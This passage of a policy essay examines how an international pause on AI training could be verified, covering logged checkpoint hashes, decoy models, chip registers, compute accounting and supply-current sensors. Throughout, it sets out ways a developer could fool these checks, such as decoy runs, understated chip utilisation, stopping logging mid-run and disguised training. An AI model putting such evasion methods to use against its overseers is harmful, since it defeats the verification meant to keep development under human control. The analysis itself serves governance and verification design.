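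### Files that go missing

If the checker asks for a file that the developer doesn't want to reveal, the developer can claim to have lost it. Honest developers lose files too, but if every loss were excused, dishonest ones could use this claim to evade all the other rules.

Shavit draws a parallel with financial audits and treats refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt. A claimed loss is more ambiguous than a refusal, but the checker can judge whether the number of losses is plausible. Suppose the developer normally loses one file in a thousand, and the checker asks for 58 at random. An honest developer has about a 6 percent chance of having lost at least one, so a single missing file is weak evidence of cheating. The chance of having lost two or more is about 1 in 600. The agreement can also require developers to report losses when they happen, because a loss reported in March is easier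 to believe than one the developer discovers on the day the checker asks.

This reasoning doesn't help with a single decoy, because losing one file does the developer little harm. But if training is exactly repeatable, a developer can regenerate a lost file from an earlier checkpoint, provided the log entry came from that training run. It therefore seems reasonable to excuse a loss only if the developer can regenerate the file.

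Where training isn't exactly repeatable, the recreated checkpoint will be close to the lost one but have a different hash. The developer can still retrain from the checkpoint before the gap to the one after it and show that the result nearly matches. That makes it likely the run was continuous, but it doesn't reveal what the missing entry contained. The agreement might count such entries as unexplained and allow a small number for accidents.

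The parties could avoid most of these arguments by keeping copies elsewhere. As it logs its most important checkpoints, such as the last one of each run, the developer could encrypt them and leave the encrypted files with a neutral organisation. The arrangement would also have to prevent the developer from losing the key, for instance by dividing it among several trustees who can reconstruct it together. Storing the copies would cost little, but rival states might still hesitate to let an encrypted copy of their best model be stored off-site, because a future attack that broke the encryption would expose the model.

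### What a convincing decoy costs

If nobody will ever inspect the file behind a hash, the developer can create a decoy with no effort by logging the hash of an empty file. If a verifier will inspect the file, it must at least be a working model. If the verifier also re-executes random segments of the training, the developer needs a training record that is almost entirely accurate, and the surest way to produce one is to do the training.

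The cost then depends on how strong the decoy has to look. The table uses Shavit's figures for the H100 chip and for runs of different sizes. The costs are based on an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour and an assumed use of 40 percent of the chips' capacity during training.

| Size of the decoy run | H100-days at full capacity | Cost | Time on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3,640 | $0.4 million | 2 hours |
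| Chinchilla | 6,670 | $0.8 million | 4 hours |
| PaLM | 29,600 | $3.6 million | 18 hours |
| 280 billion weights | 115,000 | $14 million | 3 days |
| 1 trillion weights | 1.47 million | $176 million | 37 days |
| 10 trillion weights | 150 million | $18 billion | 10 years |

A decoy as large as GPT-3 would be cheap but would fool nobody in 2026. If a developer's real run takes 90 days on 100,000 chips and costs $432 million, a decoy with a tenth of the computation would take nine days on the same chips and cost $43 million. A company that hopes to gain billions from a secret lead could easily afford that, and a government certainly could.

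Many developers could use an existing weaker model as a decoy instead of paying to train one. They already have earlier models, smaller test versions and abandoned runs, all with genuine training records. If they logged these at the time, the decoy would have a complete and accurate history, and the only false claim would be that it was the best model they had.

Decoys are much less useful for hiding how a developer used its chips. A real training run accounts only for the computation it used, so a nine-day decoy can't account for 90 days of work by 100,000 chips. To hide a secret run of that length behind honest-looking records, the developer would need another 90 days of real training, or equally many chips that nobody knew about.

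The developer could instead understate how much of its chips' capacity it uses. If the chips run at 40 percent of capacity and the developer reports 30 percent, a quarter of their computation is missing from the records. Over 90 days that is about 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or eight times the computation in the run with 280 billion weights. A verifier could test the claim by timing a few segments of the declared training on the developer's own chips to see how fast it can run.

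The decoy that takes the least extra compute is an early checkpoint from the real run. Suppose the developer logs its main run until the halfway point, labels that checkpoint as final, and continues training without logging. The chain up to that point is complete, and every segment re-executes correctly. If the developer had kept logging, the sequence numbers would show that later entries exist, and the checker could ask for them. Because it stopped, its log looks the same as that of a developer that ended its run early, and the checker would need evidence from outside the log to tell the two apart.

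## Can the log help show that training has stopped?

At the end of November 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the first and usually longest phase of training. Outsiders have to take the company's word for the delay.

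Suppose Anthropic had posted the hash of its latest checkpoint every day until January. The last checkpoint's hash would stay the same whether or not the company kept training. To continue a run, a developer loads a copy of the checkpoint onto its chips, trains the copy and saves the result as a new file, so the old file keeps its hash. The developer could also start a new model from random weights in another data centre without touching the old file.

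The developer can repeat the entry each day using only the 32-byte hash it posted the day before. Requiring it to prove that it still has the file adds little evidence that training has stopped. At the speed Meiklejohn and colleagues measured, one server could rehash a 14-terabyte checkpoint in about three hours, leaving the developer's other machines free to continue training.

Shavit warns that published transcripts would not prove that companies "*hadn't also* trained undisclosed models", and the same limit applies to the log. A transcript is evidence that one run took place, but a developer that claims to have paused is claiming that no other run did. Outsiders can check that claim only by finding out what the developer's chips were doing.

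*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) divides this work into two parts. Auditors have to confirm that the chips they can see are doing what the developer claims, and that the developer isn't using other chips they can't see. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a publisher of AI forecasts and policy proposals, argues that nearly any agreement to slow AI down needs both, unless it requires the chips to be switched off.

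### Chip registers and snapshots

Shavit proposes a register of who owns each chip, to address the problem of hidden chips. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips with features of 14 nanometres or smaller, which efficient AI training needs. An international body could count the chips as they leave these factories and track them through packaging to their first owner. If a batch went missing in transit, the last holder would be responsible. Owners would then report every chip they resold or damaged.

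Inspectors pick chips at random from the register. They check each chip's serial number to confirm that the developer still has it, read the hashes of the weight snapshots the chip has recorded, and look for signs of tampering. A developer that doesn't want inspectors in its data centre can remove the parts that store data and send the chips to a neutral site.

Shavit estimates the staff needed to catch any training run of about 10^25 FLOP, anywhere in the world, within 30 days and with 90 percent probability. With ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector handled 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 people. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. The number of inspectors needed will grow in proportion to the world's total computing power.

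A pause makes the snapshots easier to interpret. Chips that run a model for customers also hold its weights, and Shavit suggests that a verifier could trace those weights in much the same way as weights in training. If training stopped on 1 March, every later snapshot should match part of a model that existed by then. The developer would show a trusted checker the weights behind a snapshot, and the checker would look for them in the files that the developer logged before the deadline.

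A developer caught with unfamiliar weights on a chip in April could say they came from a model it finished in February, but with the log it would need a February entry to support that. If it planned to run a compact version of a model, it would have to log that version too.

Shavit notes that by 2023 companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and that governments may be unable to upgrade or even find them. The chips also do other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knows of no straightforward way for their built-in software to distinguish this work from training. Until somebody finds one, some chips would have to be exempt, and the guarantee would cover only the chips that the developer lets the verifier monitor. That is a serious weakness in a pause, because the verifier wants to know about every chip.

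### Accounting for every chip-hour

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes compute accounting, a way to cover whole data centres. The operator keeps a record of what its chips did, lets a verifier check the record, and shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation.

For example, 100,000 chips provide 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. If the developer can account for 99 percent of them, the remaining 1 percent would be enough for about 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP of training. That is slightly more than Google used for PaLM in 2022, but too little for a frontier model today.

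The accounts have to include unused chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a "guarantee processor" that would issue receipts for each chip's work and could also confirm that a chip was idle or offline. A developer could combine the receipts to show that none of its work contributed to a forbidden run and that the receipts accounted for the full capacity of its data centres. The verifier wouldn't need to see the work.

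The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its Scientific Advisory Board, says that people can verify, now or in the near future, the amount of compute and how it is divided between training and inference (running a finished model). Dean and Larsen (2026) are more cautious in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They describe a detailed method but argue that its basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat.

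Their method has four steps.

1. The company records every job on its chips, with the type of chip, the time and the chip-hours used. For research it adds the code and datasets, and for inference it adds the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training.
2. It converts the chip-hours to a common unit, such as hours on an H100, and sorts the jobs by whether they help to make AI more capable. It also estimates how much capacity was idle.
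3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and descriptions of some 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as not advancing capabilities.
4. An outside auditor verifies the figures.

In one example, a company uses 64 percent of its compute for capabilities research and 19 percent to serve customers, and leaves 7 percent idle. The rest goes to misuse monitoring, other research, and customer work that the company later trains on.

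The sorting in step 2 is difficult because much research makes models both safer and more capable. Dean and Larsen count anything that improves capabilities as capabilities work, but concede that they have no crisp definition. They also list risks that better reporting would not remove, including executives who lie, staff who conspire without their leaders' knowledge, and work on computers outside the company. They want companies to publish the figures where false statements carry legal liability, so that chief executives have a reason to check them.

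Dean and Larsen believe further auditing measures could hold the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to cheat. Whether that is good enough depends on the agreement. They mainly want companies to shift compute away from capabilities research. In one illustration, its share of total compute falls from 66 percent to 20 percent. An error of 6 percentage points couldn't hide a company's failure to make a cut that large.

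Verifying a complete pause leaves much less room for error. If the 6 percent refers to all of a company's compute, over 90 days it comes to 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP on the cluster of 100,000 chips from the earlier examples. On the newer cluster of 500,000 chips, it comes to 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, about three-quarters of what the older cluster could do in that time. Audited accounts could therefore confirm a large slowdown well before they could confirm that training had stopped.

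A dated log would make the accounts harder to revise. When the company published its fortnightly totals, it could also log a Merkle root of the full table of jobs. An auditor who arrived in June could then pick rows from March at random, knowing that the company hadn't rewritten them since. If each model name in the table came with a logged hash, the log would also fix which model the name refers to.

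The auditor could also compare the accounts with the training record. Suppose the table attributes 50 million chip-hours in February to one training run, but re-executing a few segments suggests that the logged run needed only 40 million. The developer would have to explain the other 10 million.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* argues that totals, such as total FLOP or the share of compute used for training, would probably not be enough to catch covert development by a rival state, and calls for evidence of each individual job. Devices on the data centre's cables would hash all the traffic passing through them, and the verifier would receive only the hashes. The developer would keep the traffic or be able to reproduce it. Computers built by each side would later repeat a random sample of the work.

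The design treats a missing file as a failed challenge. A mismatched result leads to an investigation, since faulty equipment could also cause a mismatch. The paper suggests that the devices might sign the roots of hash trees so that the developer couldn't drop hashes before they reached the verifier. A public log with independent witnesses would serve the same purpose.

Compute accounts also cover research into better training methods, which a checkpoint log cannot. Lifland warns that if an agreement only delays training runs, researchers will keep finding better methods in the meantime. He calls the result a "software overhang", which could produce a sudden burst of progress when training resumes. The experiments behind a better method use chip-hours, so they would appear in the accounts, but the method itself isn't a checkpoint and would not appear in the log.

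### Measuring the current that chips draw

Snapshots and accounts both depend on equipment or records inside the developer's data centre. A physical sensor can check them from outside the chip. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes such sensors as noisy and coarse but probably harder for a hostile government to manipulate than reports from the chips. A sensor so coarse that it can barely tell training from inference is also unlikely to leak a company's secrets.

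*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested one of these sensors, a Rogowski coil, which fits around a cable and measures the changing current inside it. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of a GPU's supply current while the GPU was idle, training or running inference. A statistical model learned what the current looked like during permitted work (idle time and inference) and flagged anything that looked different. The model was given no examples of training, so a verifier wouldn't have to predict how a developer might disguise it.

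The model flagged at least 99.9 percent of the short stretches of recording that contained forbidden training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five different ways. In a test of continuous monitoring, the chip alternated between declared inference and hidden training. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

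These are strong results for a small experiment. Even with no misses in 188 episodes, the true miss rate for similar episodes could be as high as about 1.6 percent. The false alarms are a bigger practical problem. At one every 8.8 hours per chip, 100,000 chips would set off about 270,000 a day. That rate is based on a single alarm, though, and the true average could plausibly be between one every hour and a half and one every two weeks. A verifier could probably ignore isolated alarms, since training a frontier model keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, but nobody has tested that at the scale of a data centre.

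Kimpson also reports that incomplete recordings of permitted work cause false alarms. When the recordings included no idle time, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the time that the chip was idle. But if the operator runs training while the verifier is making the recordings, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal and may then miss hidden training.

The log can help the verifier avoid a corrupted recording, though it can't repair one. Before the recording starts, the developer could log the hashes of the models it will run. The verifier could then recompute a sample of their outputs to confirm that the chip was doing inference. During the pause, the developer could log a declaration for each hour, such as "chip 4,117, inference, model with hash 5c…", before the verifier revealed any sensor readings. The developer then couldn't adjust its declarations to fit the readings.

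Kimpson's sensor tests whether a chip is doing permitted kinds of work, but Kimpson doesn't claim the sensor can identify the model. It also works only on chips the verifier knows about, so the verifier would still need a register like Shavit's.

### Inference only, or permitted training too?

People could keep using existing models during a pause in training. The parties could allow only inference from approved models and verify that the chips do nothing else, or they could also allow some training and verify that it stays within agreed limits. Researchers disagree about which kind of verification to build first.

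According to Lui, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a plan for delaying superintelligence until 2040, proposes inference-only verification first and verified training later. One reason to prefer this order is that training and inference need very different connections between chips. In training, large numbers of chips constantly exchange updates to the model's weights, while in inference most of what leaves a group of chips is text. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a link to the outside that is fast enough for text but too slow for training updates.

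*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that, with a year's notice, governments could securely remove the fast links or limit them to 100 kilobits a second. At that speed, sending one byte for each weight of a trillion-weight model would take about two and a half years. The paper also says that recomputing a model's outputs is probably feasible in a year, but that repeatedly wiping the chips' memory may be impractical. *Mechanisms* warns that progress in training across distant or weakly connected chips may make many such measures less reliable.

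Tools for checking inference are also further along than tools for checking training. FlashProve can already prove some facts about which model produced an answer, while Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a prototype for training to take about three years. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, describes two pilots in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Amodo is building a system that recomputes outputs on a rack of H200 chips, and the startup Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the results, including the failures.

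None of these tools is ready for wide use, so how quickly they are developed matters. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) points out that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. Verification would let operators turn them back on. If inference checks are ready years earlier, people could get their AI services back that much sooner.

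Lui warns against relying mainly on inference checks but accepts that checking training is arguably harder. The advantage of checking training is that some training could continue. During an inference-only pause, a developer couldn't retrain a public model to fix a dangerous flaw. Some proposed treaties also allow training from the start. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have a coalition led by the United States and China limit the FLOP in a training run, so its inspectors would need to tell permitted runs from forbidden ones.

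The boundary between inference and training is also unclear, because the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning are themselves inference. A verifier could establish that a data centre ran only inference and still not know whether the output helped to train a model somewhere else. That is presumably why Dean and Larsen ask companies to record which inference jobs feed into training.

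Under an inference-only agreement, each developer would log the hash of every model it wanted to keep running, including compact versions, by 1 March, and the parties would then close the list. The verifier would check that every sampled answer came from a model on the list. Nobody would need to know how the models were trained, so the entries could leave out the optimizer states, data and seeds.

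A closed list would also make decoys less attractive. A developer could still log a weaker model as its best and leave the real one out, but it then couldn't use the real one on any chip the verifier monitored, so it would lose most of the benefit of having it.

If the agreement permitted training, the list would keep growing, and the verifier would need a reason to accept each new hash. Each entry would need a training record leading back to an approved starting point, and the verifier would have to rerun parts of the recorded training. *A system overview* proposes that developers commit to every checkpoint and the training data used between checkpoints, and get approval before using any model, even internally. Baker and colleagues suggest linking the two approaches by requiring a declared training history for any model used for large-scale inference.

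Another proposal lets training continue but delays use of the resulting checkpoints. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that a developer file each checkpoint's hash with an auditor and then use that checkpoint only for safety testing for a fixed time, perhaps 10 days at first and up to 90 later. With a 10-day wait, a developer that filed a hash on 1 April could start using the checkpoint for other work on 11 April. If it trained the model further and filed a new hash on 5 April, it could not use the new checkpoint for other work until 15 April.

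This rule depends on the date of the hash, which a log can supply. Lifland notes that enforcing any such delay also means checking that no internal job runs a restricted model and that the company has accounted for all its compute. The log would show when the waiting period began, but the auditor would need the other evidence to know whether the developer had waited.

Developers can start logging before this dispute ends. If the parties first allowed only inference and later let training resume from a February checkpoint, the verifier would want to see that checkpoint's optimizer state and history. A developer that had logged only the finished weights in February could supply the optimizer state and history later, but it could no longer prove that they dated from February.
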